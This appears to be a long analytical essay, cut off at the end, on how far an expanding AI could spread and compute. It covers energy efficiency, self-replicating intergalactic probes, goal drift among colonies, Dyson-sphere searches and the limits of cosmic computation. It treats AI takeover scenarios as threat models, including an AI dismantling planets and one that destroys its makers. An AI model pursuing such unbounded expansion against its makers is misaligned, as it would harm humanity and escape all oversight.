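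Christiano's conclusion therefore changes what an expanding AI would collect more than whether it would expand. Memory is made of matter. People have stored about 10²³ bits so far, by Gurses's estimate, and the Earth could hold 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ at one bit per atom. That much memory might be enough for an AI with a modest goal for as long as the Earth lasts, but an AI that always wanted more would still have a use for every other planet.

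### How much efficiency is left

So far, humanity has increased its computing capacity mostly through efficiency. Gurses estimates the capacity humanity would have if it spent all its power on computing, by dividing the power it uses by the energy per operation of the most efficient technique of the time. In 1856 that technique was the arithmometer, a mechanical calculator that took 3.8 joules for each bit of a result. In 2025 it was an adding circuit on a chip, which takes 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, including losses in power stations. Over the same period, humanity's power use grew by a factor of just over 20. The estimated capacity rose by 16.6 orders of magnitude, and efficiency accounted for 15.2 of them, or 92 per cent.

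This pattern is recent. From the year 1 to 1946, capacity rose by 2.3 orders of magnitude, and 1.6 of those came from more power. The estimate for the year 1 assumes that Roman abacus users were as fast as a champion of 1946, so it probably understates the gain from efficiency. Efficiency has supplied 82 per cent of the growth in information storage since the scribes of the eighth century.

Efficiency can't keep improving at this rate for long with ordinary logic. Counting losses in power stations, today's gates use 5.7 orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit at room temperature. An enormous radiator at nearly the temperature of the night sky would lower that limit by two more. That leaves room for an improvement of fewer than eight orders of magnitude, about half the gain in efficiency since 1856. Power use can grow much more. The Sun puts out 13 orders of magnitude more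 power than people now use, and the galaxy puts out 11 more than the Sun.

At the limit, the number of random bits an AI can erase each second is the entropy it can get rid of each second divided by k ln 2. To raise that number, it needs more power, a colder place to send its heat, or a new place to put entropy, such as blank memory or a supply of aligned spins. Large black holes are extremely cold. One with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, so a joule dropped into it could in principle allow 40 million times as many erasures as a joule radiated to the sky. The nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light years away, so an AI might have to travel to become more efficient.

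Reversible logic is the exception, though as Gurses notes, it takes more space and more time instead.

For an AI with a linear goal, efficiency and expansion also make each other more valuable. It has to discover a better chip design only once, and can then send it to every colony by radio. A one per cent improvement is worth a hundredth of a star to an AI that has one star and a billion stars to an AI that has 10¹¹, so a larger AI can justify more research into efficiency.

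### Rebound

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this a rebound effect. If engines need half as much coal for the same work, total coal use falls when people want less than twice as much work and rises when they want more than twice as much.

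Computing looks like a strong example of greater efficiency leading to greater energy use. Counting losses in power stations, ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, used 0.53 megawatts in the 1940s, and El Capitan, today's leading supercomputer, uses 68 megawatts, nearly 130 times as much. Over that period, the energy per operation fell by 12.7 orders of magnitude. El Capitan does about 7 × 10¹⁴ times as much work as ENIAC did.

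But greater efficiency didn't cause all of this growth. The world also became richer, governments wanted bigger machines, and a list of record-breaking computers leaves out the small ones. By contrast, each hard disk now uses less power. A drive made in 2023 draws one three-hundredth of the power of IBM's first, from 1956, although people now own far more drives. Other wants are quickly satisfied; for example, nobody heats a house to 40 degrees just because insulation has made it cheap.

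A rebound happens when people have wants that they couldn't previously afford to satisfy. The history of computing shows that human demand for computation has been very far from satisfied, but this is poor evidence about a single AI, which may have one goal and no customers. If that goal is limited, greater efficiency will leave the AI with unused power.

### How quickly value levels off

Most goals may fall between those that always benefit from more output and those that need only a fixed amount. Suppose an AI has one star and considers taking a second. The table shows how much value the second star adds for goals that level off at different rates, where x is output and efficiency starts at 1.

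| Value of output x | Gain from a second star at efficiency 1 | At efficiency 100 | At efficiency 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| √x | 0.41 | 4.1 | 41 |
| log₂ x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Greater efficiency makes the second star more attractive if value grows faster than logarithmically, and less attractive if it grows more slowly. This matters when expansion has a drawback that efficiency doesn't change, such as the risk that a distant colony will become a rival. If that risk reduces the value of expanding by 0.01 for an AI with the last goal in the table, the AI should expand at efficiency 1 and stay at home at efficiency 100. If expansion has no drawbacks, even this AI should expand.

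Efficiency can therefore replace expansion only if the AI can nearly satisfy its goal at home. Some ambitious-sounding goals would easily meet this condition. For example, simulating ten billion people with today's hardware would take 6.5 × 10¹¹ watts, assuming one gate switch per operation, which is about a thirtieth of the power that people already use.

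## How far could an AI spread, and has anything like it happened elsewhere?

An AI that always gained from more matter would still have to stop somewhere, because most visible galaxies are already out of reach. The expansion of space is speeding up, so a spacecraft leaving today could never catch up with them, even at nearly the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. Nobody has built the machines to reach them, but in theory the launch would take only a few hours of the Sun's output. If it takes so little energy, it is puzzling that nobody seems to have done it already.

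### The reachable universe

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and those twice as far away recede twice as fast. Cosmologists describe this as a stretching of the space between them. Gravity keeps some groups together in spite of it, including our own Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies. To keep track of everything else, cosmologists use a map that gives each galaxy the distance it has today. If a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to now, a flash of light sent out today will eventually cover a distance on that map of

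D = ∫ c dt / a(t)

where the integral runs from now to the infinite future.

In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy makes the expansion exponential in the long run, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, light travels half as far during each doubling as during the one before. At the long-run rate, light leaving now would cover 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and never more than 17.3 billion in total. The universe is currently expanding slightly faster than that, so the actual limit is a little lower. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years.

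We can see much further than this, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light arriving now left when the galaxies (or the gas that became them) were far closer. The reachable region has less than 5 per cent of the volume of the visible region. It includes some galaxies that are receding faster than light, which happens beyond about 14.4 billion light years. A light signal can still reach them because expanding space carries the signal away from us too.

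The limit shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts about three more galaxies, or one in five billion of the total, permanently out of reach. A delay of a million years loses 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years loses 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After some 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be reachable. An AI could therefore spend a long time preparing and lose little. Making its probes 1 per cent faster would enlarge the volume they can reach by 3 per cent, which would make up for a delay of roughly 150 million years.

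All these figures depend on dark energy staying constant. If it weakened so much that the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a probe could reach. If it grew stronger, the expansion could tear galaxies apart within a finite time.

### A probe for every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization with one star could send probes to every galaxy within range. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

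Each probe's payload is a self-copying machine, like Bostrom's von Neumann probe. A cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a mass of 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree and that a gram of diamond could store 5 × 10²² bits, with two kinds of carbon atom as 0 and 1. The 30-gram figure is the most speculative number in the plan, because an acorn starts with soil, air and water, and nobody has yet made a machine of any size that can copy itself from bare rock.

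**Stopping.** A probe has to brake at its destination, so it must carry fuel. For a rocket whose exhaust has an effective speed of u, as a fraction of the speed of light, the rocket equation gives

launch mass = payload × e^(artanh(v/c)/u)

where v is the speed to be lost and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a fusion rocket u is about 0.084, so stopping 30 grams from 80 per cent of light speed takes a probe of nearly 14 tonnes. A fission rocket would need 32 million tonnes to do the same. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore limit fission probes to 50 per cent of light speed, where about 31 tonnes is enough. With antimatter, a probe of 3.2 kilograms could stop from 99 per cent.

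No one has flown a fusion or antimatter rocket, and the exponent makes the probe's mass very sensitive to how well the rocket works. If the fusion rocket released half as much energy from its fuel as assumed, the probe would weigh about 3,000 tonnes. A magnetic sail might avoid the problem by braking without propellant. The sail is a superconducting loop whose field pushes against charged particles near the target galaxy, but it is also untested.

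**Dust.** At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive anything smaller. The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is then

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous specks. For the furthest galaxies R is about 31, and they launch 40 to "guarantee" an arrival. But 40 launches give an average of 1.3 arrivals and leave a 27 per cent chance of none, so a real guarantee would take a few hundred.

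The probe's cross-section is a bigger worry. Armstrong and Sandberg set it at one square centimetre for the cruise, but at the density of water, a 15-tonne fusion probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long. A thicker probe would hit far more dust, and because R grows exponentially with the cross-section, it would need shielding. The amount of dust between galaxies is also uncertain. Ten times as much would raise R to about 7 × 10¹⁴ for the furthest galaxies, but only to 13 for a galaxy a billion light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design.

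The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of their power goes into throwing material off the planet, and turning that material into working collectors takes five years. In that time the first square kilometre can lift enough material for about 670 more, and each of these then does the same. Six rounds are enough to cover the sphere. In the preprint's simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

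The plan doesn't cover where the waste heat would go. If the nine-tenths of the energy not used for lifting material were released on Mercury, it would amount to about 50 megajoules per kilogram of the planet, several times the energy needed to vaporize the same mass of iron. Most of the processing would therefore have to happen in orbit, where there is room for radiators. That might make the work take much longer than 31 years, but even 10,000 years would be a short delay in a project lasting billions of years.

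**Launch.** Rockets would be a wasteful way to gain speed, so fixed launchers such as magnetic coilguns fire the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient and the launchers one-half. Sending two 15-tonne fusion probes to each of 762 million galaxies then takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which the swarm can supply from six hours of sunlight, the six hours of the paper's title. This is a measure of the energy needed rather than the time the launches would take, since firing 1.5 billion probes in six hours would mean 70,000 launches a second. A launcher as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate each probe at about 40,000 times the Earth's gravity, though a longer one could use a lower acceleration.

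The Sun could supply enough energy even under very pessimistic assumptions. Using the 3,000-tonne probe would raise the energy needed from six hours of the Sun's output to about 50 days, and a 500-tonne payload would raise it to 11,400 years, which is still about a millionth of the Sun's life. The probes' durability is much harder to judge. They have to work after billions of years in space, and the longest-running spacecraft so far, the two Voyagers, have lasted about 50 years.

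### What each speed buys

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates how much matter lies within range at the three launch speeds. The galaxy counts come from Armstrong and Sandberg and include only bright galaxies.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Bright galaxies | Planets and other solid matter (kg) | Stars (kg) | All matter (kg) |
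|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 7.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 5.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁵² |

A probe launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light can reach 36 times as much matter as one launched at 50 per cent. The difference is so large because volume grows as the cube of distance, and because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, which affects slow probes more. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets only a quarter as far as light could. If it stopped to refuel and speed up again, it could get nearly half as far as light, and the volume within reach would be about eight times larger.

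Stars make up less than 1 per cent of the matter in the last column. About 98 per cent is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may never be worthwhile.

### After landing

The launch crew would see a distant galaxy as it was billions of years ago, and the probe would arrive billions of years after launch. So it would have to steer itself, pick a star, and land on something like a metal-rich asteroid, which offers raw materials and sunlight without much gravity. There it would build factories, collectors, and then more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of probes to be enough to occupy nearly every star in a galaxy.

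Sunlight would probably be only the first source of power. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off about 5.7 per cent of its mass as radiation, and up to 42 per cent if the hole is spinning as fast as it can. An AI able to feed stars into black holes would get more than 50 times as much energy from them as from collecting their light. It would also lose little by arriving late, because most of the mass in distant galaxies will still be there. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the accessible galaxies takes up to 30 billion years, and reaching 90 per cent takes 60 billion. But taking stars apart and capturing the radiation from hot gas falling into a black hole is far more speculative than the launch, and nobody has worked out what it would require in similar detail.

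The colony could use this energy there or beam it home as laser light. The expansion of the universe stretches the light on the way, reducing its energy, and no beam can return from beyond about 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the limit. Only an eighth of the reachable volume lies within that distance. Sending matter back would use up most of it as propellant. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that at most 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass could be gathered in one place.

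### An agent that loses touch with itself

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how much an expanding civilization could talk to itself. Light sent today can cover 16.6 billion light years of the map by his figures, and Olson treats this as a budget. Founding a colony at distance R, with an expansion speed of v (as a fraction of light speed), uses up R/v of it. Each message between colony and home uses up another R. So n messages in turn are possible only if

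R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light years

If a civilization spreads at a fraction v of light speed, the colonies that can send at least one message home occupy 1/(1 + v)³ of its final volume. This is half at 26 per cent of light speed. Close to light speed it is an eighth, so seven-eighths of the civilization could never send a message home. The closest large galaxy outside the Local Group could exchange about 2,770 messages with us before the expansion of the universe cut it off, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70.

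An AI that cared only about its home planet should therefore stop expanding at the limit of signal range, while one that valued paperclips wherever they were could continue as far as it was able to reach. Expansion would also continue if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, even if those reasons changed along the way.

An AI could tile the universe without staying in contact with its distant copies, as long as they keep the same goal. Random copying errors are the easier threat to deal with. Suppose the AI's design takes 100 terabytes and each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping during the flight. If the probe carries 15 copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, the chance of even one wrong bit on arrival is about one in 200,000. All 15 copies would fit in a speck of diamond.

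Changes in how a machine interprets its goal are harder to prevent. A machine that can take over an unknown galaxy has to learn, and two machines that learn from different surroundings may interpret the same instruction differently. They might disagree about what counts as a paperclip, or whether the instruction still makes sense. No checksum detects this, because the stored text hasn't changed. The risk depends on how many times the AI copies itself in sequence. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of drifting, a chain of three keeps the original goal 97 per cent of the time. A civilization that spread ten million light years at a time would need 400 generations to cover four billion light years, and only 2 per cent of its furthest colonies would still have the original goal. Launching everything from one star, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, is therefore also the best way to keep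 colonies alike.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before launch could bind colonies that later lose contact. They add that a civilization unsure of its values might build some variety into its plans, since it could not renegotiate them afterwards. One advantage of isolation is that colonies whose goals have diverged can't fight once the space between them becomes uncrossable. A well-planned expansion would probably produce many separate AIs with similar goals, each controlling one cluster of galaxies. Perfectly uniform tiling is plausible only if the goal is simple enough that learning never changes how an AI interprets it.

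### Looking for the heat

An AI that ran on starlight would have to shed waste heat. If it used a Dyson swarm at 300 kelvin, the swarm would dim its star in visible light and glow in the infrared. Colonizing a galaxy should take far less time than the roughly ten billion years that many galaxies have existed, so most galaxies ought to be either uncolonized or fully colonized.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, searched about 100,000 galaxies mapped in the infrared by NASA's WISE satellite for any that a civilization had filled. For each candidate, they estimated what fraction of the starlight was being absorbed and re-emitted as heat at temperatures between 100 and 600 kelvin. No galaxy exceeded 85 per cent. Fifty emitted enough infrared to be consistent with more than 50 per cent, but ordinary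 dust has the same effect, and one of the fifty is Arp 220, a galaxy full of dust and newborn stars. Five red spiral galaxies emitted more infrared than their apparently old stars could explain, unless dust was hiding younger stars.

The search rules out galaxies in which collectors surround nearly every star and run warm. It would miss an AI that used a fifth of the starlight in a dusty spiral galaxy, but would detect one that used a few per cent in a dust-free elliptical. It would also miss an AI that shed its heat at a few kelvin, which WISE can't detect, although the missing starlight could still reveal it. Griffith and colleagues checked 1,732 radio detections of hydrogen gas for galaxies whose stars might have been hidden by collectors, and found none that were dark in visible light but bright in the infrared.

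Within our own galaxy, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years and reported seven candidates. All seven are small red stars that give off more infrared light than they should, as if a partial Dyson swarm at 100 to 300 kelvin surrounded them. But the WISE infrared telescope blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star. Radio observations soon showed that this had happened with candidate G.

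Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then examined the other six and three newer candidates. They compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared glow. For candidate C, a faint object that is probably a galaxy lies 3.5 arcseconds from the star but only 0.4 from the centre of the glow, so the object is very likely the source of the glow. Candidate B looks contaminated too, and A probably is. The results for H and J are unclear, and D, E, F and I show no obvious contamination.

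Those four are weak evidence of anything artificial. A galaxy almost exactly behind a star would leave no measurable offset, and the astronomer Andrew Blain has calculated that chance alignments with dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven original candidates. Images from the James Webb Space Telescope should separate the star from the background in at least some cases. Even if the swarms were real, they would be an odd sign of an expanding AI, which would be unlikely to use four dim stars and leave millions of their neighbours untouched.

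### What the silence implies

Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. They found about 2.6 million if the probes travelled at half the speed of light and left two billion years ago, and 388 million if they travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light and left five billion years ago. If each of the 2.6 million galaxies had a one in a million chance of producing such a launch, the probability that none did would be only 8 per cent.

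That reasoning has a flaw, because humans could not have evolved on a planet that probes had already dismantled. Anyone who asks the question must live somewhere that no such AI has reached, however common they are. Distant galaxies are better evidence, but only against slow expansion. If an AI set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, we could watch it coming for a billion years. At 99 per cent of light speed, the first sign of it would reach us only ten million years before the probes did. (Both figures ignore the expansion of space.)

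*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues, models "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires n unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. The smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, so without grabby civilizations, nearly all civilizations should arise long after ours. In the model, grabby civilizations take all the space before then, so only early arrivals like us find any free.

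The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often grabby civilizations appear, and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimate these from the history of life on Earth, when humans appeared, and the fact that we see no other civilizations. They conclude that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. If they are right, an AI from Earth would run into neighbours long before it reached the limit set by the expansion of space, and would end up with less than a five-hundredth of the 20 billion galaxies within that limit.

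The case for the model depends on whether we are early. If planets around the smallest stars rarely support complex life, most of those trillions of years don't count, and the time at which we appeared needs little explanation. The speed estimate also relies on the empty sky, so the empty sky isn't independent evidence for it. But the model does show that we could see nobody even if the universe were already half occupied.

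The silence has other possible explanations. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, intergalactic probes may be much harder to build than theory suggests, or expanding AIs may be keeping quiet, perhaps to save their energy for later. A less likely explanation is that AIs stop civilizations from spreading. An AI that destroyed its makers and then pursued an unlimited goal would change the sky as much as its makers would have, so their destruction would not explain why the stars look untouched. The explanation works only if almost every such AI also fails or loses interest in expanding.

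## How much computation could the reachable universe support?

If an AI surrounded every star it could reach with computers working at the Landauer limit at room temperature, it could erase about 6 × 10⁸⁴ bits before the stars burned out. Published estimates of the computation possible in the universe run as high as 5 × 10¹²². Most of the difference comes from the assumed temperature of the sky and from whether the estimates count bit erasures or logical operations.

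### Speed, memory and erasure

To perform a logical operation, a computer has to move some part of itself from one physical state to a clearly different one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy can manage at most

operations per second = 2E/πħ

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One electronvolt, somewhat less than the energy of a typical chemical bond, is enough for about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then works more slowly in proportion.

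The Margolus–Levitin limit applies to the energy a machine holds while it computes. A reversible machine can recover that energy afterwards, so the limit sets no minimum on energy use. It also hardly constrains present chips. The 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules used to switch a gate would allow 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but processors run at only a few billion cycles a second.

Memory has a separate limit. Jacob Bekenstein, who worked out the entropy of black holes, argued in 1981 that an object of radius R and total energy E (including the energy of its mass) can hold at most

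bits = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. For a one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Black holes reach the limit, but ordinary objects fall far short of it.

The Landauer limit restricts only erasures. With P watts of power and radiators at temperature T, a computer can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) random bits a second, however fast its gates are.

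### One kilogram in one litre

Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied these limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as energy, it has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and can perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimated its memory from the greatest entropy that this much energy could have in one litre. He assumed that all the matter had turned into radiation, which would be at 590 million kelvin and could register 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Light would take about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip, so different parts would have to work almost independently.

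Lloyd compares this computer's memory to a thermonuclear explosion. By the standard formula for radiation, it would exert a pressure of 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals on its container, hundreds of millions of times more than the strongest solid could bear. A programmer would also have to control the exact state of the radiation and shield it from every outside disturbance.

Errors impose a further limit because the laptop has to send their entropy out through its surface. Even at 590 million kelvin, the surface can carry away the entropy from only about one error per ten billion operations. To do that, the laptop would have to radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. At that rate, it would radiate the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a quarter of a nanosecond.

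Lloyd also considered a computer whose atoms stay intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed 10¹⁵ operations a second on each bit, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Heat rules out this machine unless nearly every step is reversible. A computer that sheds 100 watts at room temperature can erase 3.5 × 10²² bits a second, so it could erase only one bit for every 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Reading the whole memory once, at 10¹² bits a second, would take about 300,000 years.

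### Around a star

Dividing 10²⁶ watts, roughly a star's output, by the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin gives 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second. Writers on AI usually repeat a much lower figure, 10⁴² operations a second. It goes back to Robert Bradbury, Ćirković's co-author, who around 1999 described a "Matrioshka brain", a computer made of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. According to Gurses, Bradbury assumed that each processor operation takes 10⁻¹⁶ joules, an estimate for a mechanical computer with parts a few nanometres across. That is 35,000 times the Landauer limit. One gate switch today takes six or seven times Bradbury's figure, and a single processor operation may involve many switches. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* uses the same 10⁴² and counts about 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, which would give 4 × 10⁶² operations a second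 in total.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated the best that any shell could do. The shell absorbs a star's whole output L and radiates the same amount of energy at its own lower temperature T. If the star's surface is at temperature T*, the shell can erase

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

bits a second. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine working between those two temperatures can turn into work. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same energy would add to a heat bath at temperature T. For the Sun and a shell at 300 kelvin, r is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷.

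Wright's formula shows that nesting shells adds no computation at the Landauer limit. In the formula, r is proportional to 1/T − 1/T*. An inner shell at T₁ contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T*, and an outer shell at T₂ contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which is what the outer shell would contribute alone. If the engines fall short of the Carnot efficiency, inner shells lower the total. Nesting does help wasteful computers whose energy per operation doesn't depend on temperature, because the energy can do work again at each shell on its way out. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could get about 3.6 joules of work from each joule of starlight. Bradbury's design therefore makes sense for the hardware he had in mind, but not for hardware near the Landauer limit.

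Making a shell larger and cooler also adds little computation. The rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the rate takes 16 times as much material. A shell at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun does 27 per cent as much computing as one at the Earth's distance, with a hundredth of the material, though its machinery would have to survive about 1,250 kelvin. Wright concludes that the best use of a limited mass is usually a small, hot sphere.

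This gives an AI another reason to expand. By the same fourth-root rule, an AI that divides the material of one large shell equally between two similar stars increases its total computing by 68 per cent.

### Totals for the universe

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since the big bang. In a universe of age t and density ρ, the matter close enough for us to have learned of it has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Multiplying this by t/ħ gives

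operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

if we ignore small numerical factors. The same matter could register about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information as well. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers people had built by then had performed fewer than 10³² operations. His total is a ceiling on past computing and makes no allowance for heat. It is also the least number of operations that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's whole history.

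Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimated a limit on future computation by imagining self-copying machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines could convert the matter by squeezing it into tiny black holes, which evaporate almost at once. Only the nearest eighth of the reachable volume can send beams home, and cosmic expansion removes seven-eighths of their energy on average, so 1/64 of the total arrives, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the sky will eventually cool to the de Sitter temperature, about 2 to 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and no lower. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600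 years.

They call this a limit on all information processing, but Landauer's principle limits only erasures. The calculation also assumes that the results have to come together in one place. The limit is so high almost entirely because of the extreme cold. The same energy would allow only 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ erasures if it were radiated into today's sky at 2.7 kelvin.

Bostrom's estimate in *Superintelligence* (2014) is much lower because it relies on starlight and doesn't involve waiting. He multiplied about 10²⁰ stars by 10⁴⁷ operations a second per star and by 10¹⁸ seconds (some 30 billion years) to get 10⁸⁵ operations. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, that is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives of a century each. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's corresponding figure for biological humans as about 10³⁵. Bostrom describes 10⁸⁵ as a minimum,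 but it assumes almost perfect irreversible hardware, because 10⁴⁷ operations a second is close to the Landauer limit for the Sun at room temperature. His 2003 essay used 10⁴² operations a second per star.

Readers discussed the passage in 2026 under a LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom: how big is the cosmic endowment?* One wrote that reversible computing makes the upper bound arbitrarily high, then gave Krauss and Starkman's figure as the upper bound for ordinary physics. These statements are compatible only if the first refers to logical operations and the second to erasures. Another reader pointed out that expanding alien civilizations might take most of the space first, and someone suggested dividing the number of operations by 1,000, which would still leave 10⁸². Another doubted that counting human-like lives makes sense if future minds can copy themselves or merge into swarms. That objection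 applies to the estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives and doesn't affect the number of operations.

The masses in the previous section can be used to check Bostrom's estimate. Probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms of stars. If these stars turn 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, the light carries enough energy for 6 × 10⁸⁴ bit erasures at 300 kelvin. Feeding the same stars into black holes would raise the total to between 3 × 10⁸⁶ and 3 × 10⁸⁷. Turning all the reachable matter into energy, including dark matter, and radiating the heat at close to 2.7 kelvin would allow 8 × 10⁹¹ erasures, but nobody knows how to do that.

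The highest limit on the number of erasures is set by how much entropy the horizon bounding the reachable universe can hold. The horizon's entropy is proportional to its area, as a black hole's is, and Gurses puts its maximum at about 3 × 10¹²² k. An AI that stays within one horizon can get rid of no more entropy than that, which limits it to about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations. This is about 370 times Krauss and Starkman's figure, so an AI would run out of energy before it ran out of room for entropy.

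| Estimate | Total | What it counts | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd (2002) | 10¹²⁰ | Logical operations since the big bang | All mass counts as energy for computing; no allowance for heat |
| Bostrom (2014) | 10⁸⁵ | Operations on starlight until the stars burn out | 10²⁰ Sun-like stars; hardware near the Landauer limit at room temperature |
| Krauss and Starkman (2004) | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ | Bits erased in one place over all future time | Matter becomes radiation and returns home; the sky is as cold as it will ever be |
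| The same energy, today's sky | 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ | Bits erased in one place | As above, but with the sky at 2.7 K |
| Gurses (2026) | 5 × 10¹²² | Irreversible operations within one horizon | Entropy fills the horizon; dark energy stays constant |

Reversible computing would allow many more logical operations than erasures, but the number would still be finite. Correcting errors uses up blank bits in proportion to the length of the computation, as Reilly and Lloyd (2025) note in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. With one random bit flip per 10¹⁵ operations, a budget of 5 × 10¹²² erasures would cover about 10¹³⁶ operations.

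An AI couldn't make full use of the largest memory the horizon allows, which is 10¹²² bits. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Scott Aaronson's doctoral thesis, estimates that an ordinary computer could search only about 10⁶¹ of those bits, because in a region with many more than that, most would recede beyond the horizon during the search.

### Where the universe keeps its negentropy

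Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe:

| Component | Entropy (in units of k) |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Photons, mostly microwave background | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos from the big bang | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
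| Stars | 10⁸¹ |

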